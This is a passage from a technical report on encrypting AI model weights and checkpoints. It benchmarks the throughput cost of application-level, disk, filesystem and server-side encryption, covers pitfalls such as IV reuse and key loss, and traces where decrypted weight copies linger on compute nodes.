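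| Save to disk, NumPy | 76.0 s | 139.1 s |
| Load, PyTorch | 1.6 s | 95.3 s |
| Load, NumPy | 41.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Load into the vLLM inference engine | 7.6 s | 111.9 s |

Encryption itself accounts for little of the extra time. Saving one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.21 seconds longer with encryption. Copying the tensor to a separate buffer took 78 percent of that extra time, and AES-GCM took 22 percent. When the team loaded the same tensor, decryption took 13.5 percent of the total time, and copying the ciphertext and converting the result to a Python object took the rest. If the same share applies to the largest model, decryption took about 13 of the 95 seconds.

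PyTorch's load time rose from 1.6 to 95 seconds, but the 1.6-second baseline is too fast to be a disk read. Reading 65 GB in that time requires about 42 GB per second, while a hard disk reads around 0.25 GB per second and would need more than four minutes. The files were almost certainly already in the page cache, since the whole model fits easily in the server's memory. PyTorch could use the cached data in place, whereas NumPy copied each tensor first, which probably explains most of the difference between the two baselines.

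All the other times in the table are also too short for the file to have been read from a hard disk, since even the encrypted load ran at about 0.7 GB per second. The experiment therefore measures the prototype's overhead when the data is already in memory. If the server had to read the file from its hard disk, the same 94 extra seconds would add about 36 percent to the loading time, or less if the software decrypted one tensor while reading the next.

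Much of the remaining overhead is specific to the prototype, which held up to three copies of a tensor in memory during loading and so roughly tripled peak memory use in PyTorch. The newer CryptoTensors can pass decrypted data to Python without the last copy. A faster processor also reduces decryption time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit for AES-256-GCM on one core of a recent Intel server processor at about 13.9 GB per second, at which speed one core could decrypt the 65 GB in under 5 seconds. Tensorizer avoids extra buffers by encrypting in place and reaches 31 GiB per second on about 26 cores.

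Once the model was loaded, encryption had no clear effect on generation speed, because the accelerators were working with plaintext.

### Storage features that stop working

Some operating system and storage features need to read the data. Application-level encryption disables them unless the program does the same work before encrypting or after decrypting.

**Shared memory-mapped files.** A program can map a file into its memory and read it straight from the page cache. If eight processes on a node map the same 65 GB model, they can share one copy. With application-level encryption, the page cache holds only ciphertext, so each process decrypts its own copy. Eight copies would take 524 GB, more than the total memory of the server Zhu and colleagues used.

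One solution is for a single process to decrypt the model into shared memory that the others can read. If the processes need different parts of the model, each can decrypt only its own part. Filesystem encryption on the node avoids the problem because it decrypts data on the way into the page cache, which the processes share. Both the shared memory and the page cache hold plaintext that other programs on the node may be able to reach.

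**Compression.** Trained weights can be compressed, even though they look random. The most common 16-bit format for weights, BF16, uses 8 bits of each number for the exponent, which sets its rough size. Cloudflare's *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) reports that these 8 bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, because most weights are of similar size. The other 8 bits hardly compress, so compression saves at most 5.4 of every 16 bits, or about a third. *Unweight* describes making a language model 22 percent smaller with no change to its weights. The same reduction would save 440 GB on the example cluster's 2 TB weights file.

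A storage system can't make any of these savings on ciphertext, so the program has to compress the data before encrypting it. Compressed tensors vary in length, so the header has to record their new positions. The loader also has to decompress them.

The order of steps also matters when software moves large data elsewhere. Mistral AI's *Encryption*, a guide to the company's workflow service, describes compressing and offloading data before encryption, so that the service handles only an encrypted reference. Anyone who copies this order should check that the offloaded data is encrypted too.

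**Deduplication.** Some storage systems keep a single copy of data that appears in several files. IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft internet standard, describes one method that splits files into chunks based on their content and identifies each chunk by its hash. If each save uses a fresh data key and IV, the same tensor produces different ciphertext each time, so the storage system finds no duplicates.

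Losing the storage system's deduplication matters little for checkpoints from ordinary training, because the optimizer changes nearly every weight between them. It matters more for a collection of fine-tuned models (existing models that someone has trained further) if they share layers that stayed the same. The program that saves the models can deduplicate those layers by writing each unchanged tensor once and referring to it from later files.

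Another approach calculates each key from the file's contents, so identical files produce identical ciphertext. Peergos' *Encryption*, documentation for a private file-sharing network, rejects this because it leaks which files someone is storing. With model weights, an outsider could encrypt a public model the same way and check whether the archive contains it.

Several teams can share one encrypted copy of a model. In IETF's *SAFE* (2026), a draft format for encrypted files, each recipient of the same ciphertext gets a separately wrapped copy of the data key.

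**Direct transfer to accelerators.** NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data from a drive to accelerator memory without passing through host memory. On some systems, this provides at least twice the peak bandwidth of the path through the processor, according to NVIDIA's *Overview Guide*. The inference engine vLLM can use GPUDirect Storage to load Safetensors files, as vLLM's *Loading Model weights with fastsafetensors* explains. If the processor has to decrypt the weights, they must still pass through host memory.

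Other encryption layers on the node have the same problem. AMD states that dm-crypt breaks the direct path in AMD's equivalent of GPUDirect Storage. IBM Storage Scale does not support GPUDirect Storage for encrypted files and handles them in a slower compatibility mode. A self-encrypting drive should keep the direct path, because it decrypts the data before sending it.

### Decrypting on the accelerator

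If the accelerator could decrypt the weights itself, ciphertext could take the direct path. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that AES-256-GCM takes about 75 operations per byte, while an NVIDIA H100 accelerator can do 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations per second. At that rate, the H100 could decrypt 26 TB per second, but it reaches that rate only when multiplying matrices, which is very different work from AES.

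Measured speeds are far lower. In *A High-Throughput AES-GCM Implementation on GPUs for Secure, Policy-Based Access*, Lemes-Perera, Alarcon and colleagues (2026) decrypted astronomical images on several accelerators. On an H100, the decryption code took 0.026 seconds for a file of about 600 MB, or roughly 23 GB per second. But the whole process of opening a 3.4 GB encrypted file took 8.0 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for an unencrypted one.

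Most of the delay must come from steps other than cryptography, such as moving data, although the paper attributes much of it to calculating the authentication tag. For the 600 MB file, authenticated decryption took 0.86 seconds longer than decryption alone, but all the cryptographic code on the H100 ran in 0.026 seconds. The test also returned the plaintext to host memory, which a training job wouldn't need to do, and used 128-bit keys, which are shorter than the 256 bits that RAND and the EU code specify. The results show that an accelerator can decrypt quickly, but not that a model would load faster this way.

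NVIDIA accelerators already decrypt incoming data in confidential computing mode, but this encryption only protects data in transit from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how the host encrypts the data under a temporary session key. The accelerator doesn't have the data key for a stored file, so the host has to decrypt the file and encrypt it again under the session key. Asad and Grunseid measured these transfers at about 10 GB per second per accelerator.

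A more practical option for now is to decrypt on the processor while other work is going on. *FlexServe* (2026), a system for running language models on phones, loads and decrypts one layer while computing with the previous one. It can also use encryption hardware on the path from storage, so the processor doesn't have to do the decryption. Tensorizer similarly decrypts chunks while later ones are still downloading.

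### Encrypting only some tensors

CryptoTensors lets the user choose which tensors to encrypt. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 399 tensors, by encrypting random selections of different sizes. With 10 percent of the tensors encrypted, saving the model took only about 5 percent longer. They suggest encrypting just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model, and cite research showing that a small fraction of the weights has an outsized effect on a model's output.

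Their experiment measured only time and memory. They did not try to repair or use a partly encrypted model, so the results can't show how much protection partial encryption gives. Ten percent of the tensors may also contain much less than 10 percent of the weights. In Qwen3's architecture, more than a third of the tensors are short lists of scaling factors that make up a tiny part of the file.

Without the encrypted tensors, the model probably won't work as it is, but a thief can try to replace them. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the thief can try the public tensors. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), which studies models whose weights are scrambled instead of encrypted, notes that fine-tuned weights often stay close to the public originals, which can help an attacker. If the model was trained from scratch, the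 thief could keep the readable tensors fixed and train only the missing ones, which should cost far less than training the whole model. RAND also warns that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to be useful, which is another reason not to leave 90 percent readable.

Partial encryption saves little time. Encrypting all 399 tensors added 13.5 seconds to a 24-second save, and most of the added time was probably spent on copying that better software can avoid. Partial encryption makes sense when the unencrypted part is already public. For example, a team that trains a small add-on for a public model can encrypt the add-on and leave the public weights unencrypted.

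### Mistakes that defeat the encryption

**Reusing an IV.** If a program encrypts two tensors with the same data key and IV, anyone who has both ciphertexts can XOR them to get the XOR of the plaintexts:

$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

Reusing an IV is especially dangerous in fine-tuning because the first checkpoint may be identical to a public model. The attacker then already knows $P_1$ and can calculate every weight in $P_2$. Reuse can also expose the key that AES-GCM uses for its authentication tags, which lets the attacker forge them.

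This mistake could easily happen when a training program resumes from a checkpoint, because the program restores the state of its random number generator. If it also draws IVs from that generator, it will produce the same ones again. IVs should come from the operating system's generator, as they do in the CryptoTensors code. Using a new data key for every tensor adds protection, since a repeated IV is harmless under a different key.

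Using one key for a whole archive eventually causes trouble even with properly random IVs. Lemes-Perera and colleagues give the chance that two of $N$ random 12-byte IVs match as about

$$P \approx \frac{N^2}{2 \cdot 2^{96}}$$

and note that NIST recommends changing the key as $N$ approaches $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. In 2 MiB chunks, the example cluster's 10 PB archive needs 4.8 billion IVs. The chance of a match is still only about 1 in 7 billion, but the archive would pass NIST's limit at around its 643rd checkpoint.

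**Losing the key.** Tensorizer can generate a random key, but the user has to save it because nobody can recover the file without it. With CryptoTensors, the operator needs backups of the wrapping key and of each file's header, which holds the wrapped data keys. A format like SAFE can wrap the data key a second time under a recovery key that the operator keeps offline. Before deleting an unencrypted original, the operator should load the encrypted copy on a different machine, using only the keys and files that would remain if the first machine were lost.

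**Using one key for several models.** Tensorizer accepts an existing key file, so it is easy to reuse one key for many models. Anyone who copies that key from one node can decrypt every one of those models they can download. Sharing a CryptoTensors wrapping key between models has the same effect, even though each tensor has its own data key. An operator who has shared a wrapping key can use the library's rewrapping functions to give each model its own, without re-encrypting the weights.

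**Saving plaintext by accident.** In CryptoTensors, the user turns on encryption by passing an extra setting to the save function. If the user forgets the setting, the function writes an ordinary Safetensors file and reports no error. A check before upload can catch this by rejecting any file that lacks encryption fields or a valid signature. The opposite mistake is loading an encrypted file with an ordinary Safetensors loader, which accepts the file and treats the ciphertext as weights, so the model produces nonsense.

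**Leaving temporary files behind.** Tensorizer's example command reads an unencrypted file called "original.tensors" and writes an encrypted copy, leaving the original on the drive. If the drive is solid-state, the data may remain in its spare areas even after the file is deleted. It is safer to encrypt the tensors in memory and never write the plaintext file. If a conversion tool needs a plaintext file, the operator can put it on a scratch drive with its own encryption and destroy that drive's key after the job.

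## Measuring and budgeting the throughput cost

At most layers, as in the CryptoTensors prototype, the cipher is fast and most of the delay comes from the surrounding work. The loss of throughput therefore depends on which machine does the encrypting and how busy it already is.

A single processor core can encrypt several gigabytes per second. *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs* (Biggers, 2024) measured AES-XTS with 256-bit keys on an Intel Ice Lake processor at 5.1 GB/s with older instructions and 10.2 GB/s with the newest ones. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured about 6.2 GB/s for AES-XTS and 4.5 GB/s for AES-GCM in the Linux kernel on recent AMD server processors. The calculations below assume 5 GB/s per core.

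### Where each layer does its work

| Layer | What does the encrypting | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | The drive's controller | Nothing measurable |
| Software disk encryption | The processor of the machine that opens the disk | Processor cores, once several fast drives share them |
| Server-side encryption | The storage service's processors | Processor cores for large objects, KMS calls for small ones |
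| Filesystem encryption on the node | The compute node's processor | The number of requests in progress at once |
| Application-level encryption | The compute node's processor | Extra copies in memory |

A KMS call adds the same wait regardless of object size. In a Ceph test described below, reading a 64 KiB object took about 3 milliseconds and reading a 4 MiB object took about 42, both without server-side encryption. A 2-millisecond KMS call would make the small read two-thirds longer and the large one only 5 percent longer.

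### Large writes and small reads

Encryption time grows with the number of bytes, while thread switches and network round trips take about the same time for every request. At 5 GB/s, a core decrypts a 4 KiB read in less than a microsecond. Small reads on a Ceph cluster took about 130 microseconds when the program waited for each one to finish, so the cipher accounts for less than 1 percent of that time. If encryption slows small reads by much more than that, the cause is the extra steps around the cipher.

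A checkpoint consists of far larger requests, so the fixed costs hardly matter and the encryption rate does. The result then depends on whether the system can encrypt one piece while the drive writes another. For a drive with speed $D$ and $n$ cores that each encrypt at speed $E$, the throughput is roughly

$$R_{\text{one at a time}} = \frac{1}{1/D + 1/E}, \qquad R_{\text{overlapped}} = \min(D,\ nE)$$

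Suppose a drive writes 10 GB/s and a core encrypts 5 GB/s. If the core and the drive take turns, throughput is 3.3 GB/s. If two cores encrypt continuously while the drive writes, throughput rises to 10 GB/s.

Overlap requires several requests in progress at once. Filesystems can arrange this by reading data before the program needs it and writing data after the program has moved on. Wayne Sawdon of IBM explained in 2016 that this can hide the time encryption takes in Storage Scale, but not for random reads and synchronous writes. In a 2019 talk on Lustre's design, Whamcloud described a client that encrypts the pages of each request one after another and uses more cores only when there are more requests. If the client still works this way, a process that writes one large file with few requests in progress may be limited to the speed of one or two cores. In 2023, Whamcloud described the performance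 of Lustre 2.15 as good, but an operator should still test it with the number of writers the training job uses.

Slower reads of training data often don't matter. In *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a language model with 3 billion parameters read less than 50 KiB per second from the drive while keeping an NVIDIA H100 accelerator busy. For images, medical scans and speech, the drive could deliver at least 30 times as much data as training used. Even if it lost 80 percent of its throughput, it could deliver at least six times what one accelerator needed. Eight accelerators sharing the drive could use up that margin.

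### Self-encrypting drives and LUKS on one server

Sovereign Cloud Stack (SCS), an open-source cloud software project, tested disk encryption in 2023 because its members were debating whether to turn it on by default. With self-encrypting drives, any slowdown was within measurement error. But when the test server restarted, its firmware stopped to prompt for each drive's password and then rejected the correct one, so SCS advised against using these drives in servers until vendors fix the problem.

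LUKS gave very different results depending on how many requests were in progress. The table lists the throughput lost on sequential transfers of 4 MiB each:

| Drives | Operation | One request at a time | 32 requests in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NVMe drive | Read | 71% | 2% |
| One NVMe drive | Write | 66% | 0.3% |
| Three NVMe drives as one volume | Read | 81% | 50% |
| Three NVMe drives as one volume | Write | 82% | 16% |

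With one drive and 32 requests, the encryption overlapped with the drive's own work and barely reduced throughput. Three drives were enough to push every core of the server's 24-core AMD EPYC 7402P processor to 100 percent. Reads slowed more than writes, probably because the drives read faster than they write, so there is more data to decrypt each second than to encrypt.

The losses would be somewhat larger with the 256-bit keys that RAND and the EU code specify. SCS chose a 256-bit setting, which AES-XTS splits into two 128-bit keys. In a test of the cipher alone on one of SCS's servers, it ran 16 percent slower with two 256-bit keys.

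Linux disk encryption has also become more efficient. Cloudflare (2020) reported making it at least twice as fast on its own servers, and Linux 5.9 and later offer settings that skip dm-crypt's internal queues.

### Ceph with encrypted disks

In 2023 the Ceph project published *Ceph Reef Encryption Performance*, a test with five storage servers and five client machines. Each had a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor, six NVMe drives and a 100 Gb/s network connection. The table gives the throughput of random reads and writes compared with unencrypted disks:

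| Configuration | 4 MB reads | 4 MB writes | 4 KB reads | 4 KB writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKS, default settings | 98% | 55% | 90% | 83% |
| LUKS, tuned | 99% | 69% | 89% | 83% |

These numbers come from the article's tables on LUKS settings. Its later tables reuse those row labels, but their results seem to come from network encryption tests, so those tables are unreliable.

Large writes lost far more throughput than large reads, the reverse of the SCS result with three drives. One likely reason is that Ceph kept three copies of all data, so the servers encrypted every written byte three times but decrypted only one copy of each byte that a client read. The reads had also reached the network's limit of about 11 GB/s per machine, which left the processors time to spare for decryption. Encryption as much as doubled the system's processor use during reads, so the read loss might be larger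 than 2 percent on a faster network.

The tuning changed one setting. By default, dm-crypt hands encrypted writes to a single thread, which sends them to the drive. With the tuned setting, each thread that encrypts data also sends it to the drive. The test system's Linux kernel was too old for the settings that skip dm-crypt's queues. Josh Baergen tried those settings separately on Ceph and found that they cut processor use by almost half for large sequential writes under heavy load.

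### Ceph with an encrypted network

An operator who relies on disk encryption should also budget for network encryption. Nelson (2024), in *A Journey to 1 TiB/s*, tested network encryption on 63 servers with 630 NVMe drives in total, 48-core AMD EPYC 9454P processors and two 100 Gb/s connections per server. Turning on Ceph's encrypted mode reduced large-read throughput from about 1 TiB/s to around 750 GiB/s. Other operations slowed less.

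Nelson had no separate client machines left, so he ran the test programs on the storage servers. Each processor had to serve and encrypt data, run its own test programs and decrypt the data they received. A cluster with separate compute nodes might lose less throughput.

A later Ceph test on 12 servers supports this. Encrypting internal traffic reduced throughput for 4 MiB objects by only 0.3 percent for reads and 4.8 percent for writes. But the network was already the bottleneck, so these results can't be used to predict the slowdown on a faster network.

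### Server-side encryption at the Ceph gateway

The 12-server test is part of *Benchmarking the Ceph Object Gateway*, which Ceph published in 2025. Each server had two 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6438N processors, 24 NVMe drives and a network limit of 100 Gb/s. In the server-side encryption tests, up to eight client machines ran 64 threads each. The baseline already included TLS and encrypted internal traffic.

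For 4 MiB objects, Ceph reports that server-side encryption cut write throughput by 10 percent and read throughput by 45 percent when the gateway also handled TLS. When the load balancer handled TLS instead, the losses were 23 percent for writes and 26 percent for reads.

The 45 percent figure doesn't fit the latency reported beside it. If every thread always has one request in progress, then

$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{threads} \times \text{object size}}{\text{latency}}$$

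With 512 threads and 4 MiB objects, the top of the fraction is 2,048 MiB. Dividing by each reported latency gives:

| Test | Latency | Calculated throughput | Reported throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, baseline | 23 ms | 89,000 MiB/s | 85,951 MiB/s |
| Reads, encrypted, TLS at the gateway | 25 ms | 81,900 MiB/s | 46,815 MiB/s |
| Reads, encrypted, TLS at the load balancer | 32 ms | 64,000 MiB/s | 63,574 MiB/s |
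| Writes, baseline | 44 ms | 46,500 MiB/s | 44,121 MiB/s |
| Writes, encrypted, TLS at the gateway | 50 ms | 41,000 MiB/s | 39,643 MiB/s |
| Writes, encrypted, TLS at the load balancer | 57 ms | 35,900 MiB/s | 33,922 MiB/s |

Five of the six rows agree to within 6 percent. The exception is encrypted reads with TLS at the gateway, where the latency should be about 44 milliseconds but is listed as 25. If the 25-millisecond figure is right, encryption slowed these reads by only about 5 percent.

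Ceph attributes the slow reads to the KMS, which has to unwrap a key for every object. But waiting for the KMS would also have raised latency. The reported throughput requires about 11,700 unwrapped keys per second, and the KMS evidently handled 15,900 in the test with TLS at the load balancer. An error in the measurement or the table seems more likely. Until someone repeats the test, encryption could reduce read throughput in this setup by anywhere from 5 to 45 percent.

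### Newer processors and network cards

Sommer and colleagues tested LUKS in October 2026 on AMD EPYC 9004-series servers with a fast NVMe drive, using Linux 6.17 in a virtual machine with 64 virtual processors. Encryption reduced reads from 13.4 to 10.3 GB/s, a loss of 23 percent, and raised processor use from 26 to 38 percent. Adding a separate hash to detect altered sectors reduced reads to 5.9 GB/s. Newer processors haven't eliminated the slowdown, partly because drives have become faster too.

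Confidential computing reduced throughput more than LUKS did. In a virtual machine with encrypted memory, the same drive delivered 6.6 GB/s without disk encryption and 4.1 GB/s with it. The drive can't access encrypted memory directly, so the system has to copy all data through an unencrypted buffer.

Sommer and colleagues wrote their own storage software to avoid most of these slowdowns. It encrypts some data while the drive is transferring other data. Adding encryption and integrity checks lengthened a 256 GB test by less than 1 percent. Without this overlap, the test took 70 to 76 percent longer. The software also saved a 105 GB checkpoint at about 6.5 GB/s, as fast as an ordinary unencrypted filesystem in the same kind of virtual machine. But it uses AEGIS-128X4, a fast cipher with 128-bit keys. Switching to AES-GCM with 256-bit keys made the 256 GB test about 20 percent longer, because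 AES-GCM couldn't keep up with the drive.

Some network cards have their own processors and encryption circuits, so they can encrypt data without using the server's cores. *Hazel* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with NVIDIA's BlueField-3 card and a drive on another server, connected at 100 Gb/s. The system encrypts data on the compute node's card and also detects altered or outdated sectors. It reduced the throughput of large reads by 1 to 2 percent and slowed a simulated training job by about the same amount.

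Small requests slowed down more. With one core sending requests, small reads were 40 to 50 percent slower, and they came close to the unencrypted rate only with four or five cores. Small random writes stayed 66 percent slower with the check for outdated data turned on. On the same equipment, dm-crypt with AES-XTS matched the drive's full speed but used about 30 percent of the processor, so the card's main benefit for large transfers is freeing that processor capacity.

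The encryption circuit itself can add very little delay. In *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), an AES circuit built into a network card's data path added 25 nanoseconds, though that design encrypts network traffic rather than stored data.

### The example cluster's checkpoint

The example cluster needs 233 GB/s to write its 14 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds. The table applies the measured losses to that target, assuming the storage system reaches exactly 233 GB/s without encryption.

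| Where encryption happens | Share of unencrypted speed | Time to write 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drives | 100% | 60 s |
| LUKS on the storage servers, default settings | 55% | 110 s |
| LUKS on the storage servers, tuned | 69% | 87 s |
| Server-side encryption, TLS at the gateway | 90% | 67 s |
| Server-side encryption, TLS at the load balancer | 77% | 78 s |
| Compute nodes, before writing starts | – | 63 s |
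| Compute nodes, while writing | – | About 60 s |

The LUKS and server-side figures come from different clusters, so the table doesn't show which of those two layers is faster. To keep the 60-second target with LUKS, the operator would need about 1.8 times as much write capacity at the default settings, or 1.4 times with the tuned setting.

Encrypting checkpoints on the compute nodes takes little time because the work is split across 1,024 machines. Each node has 13.7 GB to encrypt, which takes one core about 3 seconds. If the storage servers encrypt instead and keep three copies, as in Ceph's 2023 test, they have to process 700 GB/s, enough to occupy 140 cores. An encrypting network card would therefore make little difference to checkpoint saves if installed in the compute nodes, but it could free many cores in the storage servers.

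The nodes also need spare processor time. Andersen and colleagues found that training language models used only about 4 percent of the host's processor, while training on images used 34 to 38 percent with the standard PyTorch data loader. Language-model training therefore leaves more processor time for encryption.

One run in Lockwood's survey saved every 40 minutes, or 36 times a day. If training stops during each save, the 50 seconds that LUKS adds to each save with default settings would, at that rate, stop all 1,024 nodes for another 30 minutes a day.

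### When asynchronous checkpointing hides the delay

With synchronous checkpointing, training waits until the whole checkpoint is in storage. With asynchronous checkpointing, it waits only for the copy to host memory, and the nodes write the checkpoint in the background. Encryption on the way to storage becomes part of the background work. The time lost per checkpoint is then

$$\text{stall} = C + \max(0,\ W - T)$$

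where $C$ is the time to copy the data to host memory, $W$ is the time to encrypt and write it, and $T$ is the training time before the next checkpoint. As long as $W$ is shorter than $T$, slower writing does not delay training.

Andersen and colleagues measured synchronous and asynchronous saves with an 18 GiB checkpoint, one H100 and a local NVMe drive. A synchronous save stopped training for 28.6 seconds and an asynchronous one for 8.4 seconds. With a save every 100 training steps, training kept 89 percent of its normal speed asynchronously and 70 percent synchronously. With a save every 10 steps, it kept only 23 percent asynchronously and 19 percent synchronously, because each save had to wait for the previous write to finish. Asynchronous saving was worthwhile once the saves were more than about 32 steps apart.

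The background write of 18 GiB took about 20 seconds, a rate of less than 1 GB/s. The drive is rated at 4 GB/s, so the software was slower than the drive. One core could encrypt the same data in about 4 seconds. Even if encryption and writing did not overlap at all, encryption would raise the break-even point only from 32 steps to about 38.

At the same copying speed, a node in the example cluster would need about 6 seconds to copy its 13.7 GB to host memory. If the cluster saves every 40 minutes, training stops for those 6 seconds whether the background write takes 60 seconds or 110. If a team saved after every 90 seconds of training, the unencrypted write would still finish before the next save, as would tuned LUKS, at 87 seconds. LUKS with default settings would add 20 seconds of waiting to every save.

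Real save times can vary much more than this. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on NVIDIA models for robotics and other physical tasks, reports that saving the larger model to an object store took 167 seconds on average, with a range of 40 to 736 seconds. Even the slowest save finished within the 30 minutes between checkpoints, and asynchronous saving shortened training by 9 percent. The smaller model took 72 seconds to save on average, and its training time fell by 4 percent. Both reductions are close to the average save time divided by 30 minutes, as one would expect if asynchronous saving removed almost all of the delay. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes the effect of asynchronous saving on training as negligible.

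Asynchronous saving doesn't always work this well. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes systems that handle the parts of a checkpoint one after another, reserving host memory for each part, copying it and only then writing it. This can make asynchronous saving slower than synchronous saving. Each unfinished checkpoint also takes up host memory, so a cluster that produces checkpoints faster than it can encrypt and write them eventually runs out of memory.

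A slower background write also increases the work lost in a failure, because a run that fails before the write finishes has to restart from the previous checkpoint. If the write takes 50 seconds longer, each failure loses an average of 50 more seconds of work. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training, almost eight a day, this adds up to about six minutes a day, much less than the 30 minutes lost with synchronous saving.

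### How to run a test

The published results differ so much that an operator should measure the cost on the intended hardware before buying extra capacity. A useful test goes as follows:

1. Measure the parts separately: the drives with a tool such as fio, the network with iperf, and the cipher with the command "cryptsetup benchmark". The slowest one sets the highest speed the test can reach.
2. Run an unencrypted baseline, then turn on one encryption layer and change nothing else. Record the processor, kernel version, cipher and key length.
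3. Test 4 KiB and 4 MiB requests, first one at a time and then with at least 32 in progress. Fill the drives with data before testing reads.
4. Add client machines until the throughput stops rising.
5. Save and reload a full-size checkpoint from every node while a training job is running. Time the pause in training and the background write separately, and record the slowest node as well as the average, because the whole job waits for the slowest.
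6. Repeat each test several times, and record processor use on the nodes, gateways and storage servers.

Write tests should call fsync, which waits until the data has reached storage. Otherwise, timing may end while the data is still in the page cache. For reads, SCS bypassed the page cache and cleared it before each run.

The unencrypted baseline needs as much attention as the encrypted run. Nelson's cluster was initially slow for reasons unrelated to encryption. Turning off a memory-protection feature greatly sped up large transfers, and rebuilding Ceph with the right compiler settings doubled the speed of small random writes. If the operator had measured the effect of encryption before fixing these problems, they could have masked most of the slowdown it caused.

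Several signs suggest that a test has gone wrong:

- **Reads faster than the drives.** The data came from memory, as in the CryptoTensors loading tests. According to Oracle's *Performance Impact of Encryption*, its ZFS storage systems keep decrypted data in memory, so repeated reads there can make decryption look almost free.
- **Encryption that speeds things up.** In one SCS test on hard disks, small sequential writes were about six times as fast with LUKS. SCS suspected that LUKS had changed how the system queued the writes, so the comparison measured more than encryption.
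- **Throughput that doesn't match latency.** Multiplying the number of threads by the object size and dividing by the latency should roughly give the reported throughput.
- **Idle clients.** If a few clients send one request at a time, the storage servers spend much of the test waiting and have plenty of time to encrypt. A full training job may not leave them that time.
- **A baseline limited by the network.** If the encrypted and unencrypted runs both stop at the network's maximum speed, the result holds only for that network. The operator should check how much processor time was left and repeat the test after any network upgrade.

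## Finding and limiting decrypted copies on compute nodes

The cached data that can distort a throughput test is also a security problem, because it may be decrypted weights from a job that finished hours ago. The operating system, storage clients and crash handlers make these copies to save time or help with debugging, usually without anyone deciding to keep them. The copies often end up outside the encryption that protects the original file.

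### What the page cache holds

When a program reads a file, Linux normally loads the contents into the page cache and keeps them there until it needs the memory for something else. On a node with plenty of spare memory, they can stay there for days. The cache holds plaintext if the data is decrypted before it gets there, as it is with self-encrypting drives, dm-crypt and filesystem encryption. Server-side encryption has the same result, because the node receives the file already decrypted.

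The Linux kernel documentation describes how fscrypt handles reads and writes. For a read, the kernel loads ciphertext into a page of memory and decrypts it in place, and programs can't see the page until decryption has finished. For a write, the kernel usually encrypts into a temporary buffer and sends that to the drive, because encrypting in place would destroy the plaintext that the page cache has to keep. A node that saves its 13.7 GB share of a checkpoint to an fscrypt directory can therefore still have the plaintext in its page cache afterwards.

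With application-level encryption, the page cache holds only ciphertext, and the plaintext is in the memory of the process that decrypted it. The kernel frees that memory when the process exits. But if a process decrypts a model into a shared-memory file for other processes to use, the file can stay in memory until someone deletes it or the node restarts.

### What one job leaves behind

Suppose the example cluster's operator evaluates the finished model on four nodes with eight accelerators each. The 2 TB of weights are in an S3 bucket with SSE-KMS. The nodes read them through Mountpoint, an AWS program that presents a bucket as a directory, and the operator has turned on its local cache. The weights then take the following path:

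1. S3 decrypts the files and sends them over TLS. Each node receives a quarter of the weights, or 500 GB.
2. Mountpoint passes the data to the loading program and saves a copy on the node's drive. Writing that copy also fills the page cache.
3. The loader collects the tensors in its own memory or in shared memory, then sends 62.5 GB to each accelerator.
4. If memory runs short, the kernel moves some of the loader's memory to swap, a part of the drive that serves as an extension of main memory.
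5. The job ends. If it crashes, Linux may write a core dump, a file containing the memory of the crashed process.

The table lists what can remain on each node, and what would remain if the operator had encrypted the weights in the application.

| Copy | Size per node | How long it lasts | With application-level encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountpoint's local cache | Up to 500 GB | Until the bucket is unmounted or mounted again | Ciphertext |
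| Page cache | Up to 500 GB | Until the kernel needs the memory or someone evicts the pages | Ciphertext |
| Shared-memory files | Up to 500 GB | Until someone deletes them or the node restarts | Plaintext |
| Freed process memory | Up to 500 GB | Until the kernel reuses it | Plaintext |
| Swap | Whatever the kernel moved there | Until new data overwrites it | Plaintext |
| Core dump | Up to the size of the crashed process | Until someone deletes it | Plaintext |

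Even without swapping or a crash, the local caches and page caches on the four nodes can hold 4 TB of plaintext, twice the size of the model. If the bucket stays mounted and the scheduler picks four different nodes for each evaluation, 256 evaluations would leave a quarter of the model on every node in the cluster. For some models, a quarter might be enough to reach RAND's danger point.

### Storage clients that cache files on the node

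According to AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint*, the local cache stores object contents unencrypted, and the operator should restrict access to the cache directory. Mountpoint deletes the cached contents when it first mounts a bucket and when it unmounts the bucket, so a node that keeps the bucket mounted between jobs also keeps the cache.

Mountpoint can also copy objects of up to 1 MB into a second bucket that many nodes share. Anyone with access to the second bucket can read the copies, even if the original bucket's rules would block them. Mountpoint never deletes these copies. AWS recommends using a dedicated bucket that only Mountpoint clients can open.

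Google Cloud's documentation for its equivalent, Cloud Storage FUSE, says cached files are in "an encrypted format", but the project's own documentation, *Read/Writes*, says the format is unencrypted. Both warn that any user or process with access to the cache directory can read the files. That warning makes sense only if the client does not encrypt them, so operators should treat the cache as plaintext.

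Cloud Storage FUSE may leave data in its cache directory after an unmount or restart, and Google Cloud recommends deleting it. The client can also cache much more than a program reads. If a program's first read of a file starts at the beginning and the file fits in the cache, the client downloads the whole file. A Safetensors file begins with its header, so a script that only lists the tensors in the example model could copy all 2 TB of weights to the node's drive. The operator can prevent this with a setting that excludes files by name.

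Writing can also leave files on the drive. Since version 3.0, Cloud Storage FUSE normally uploads new files directly from memory, using about 96 MiB for each open file. But if a program writes out of order or edits an existing file, the client first writes the data to a temporary file on the drive. If the client never receives a request to finish saving, the temporary file stays there until the operator unmounts the bucket.

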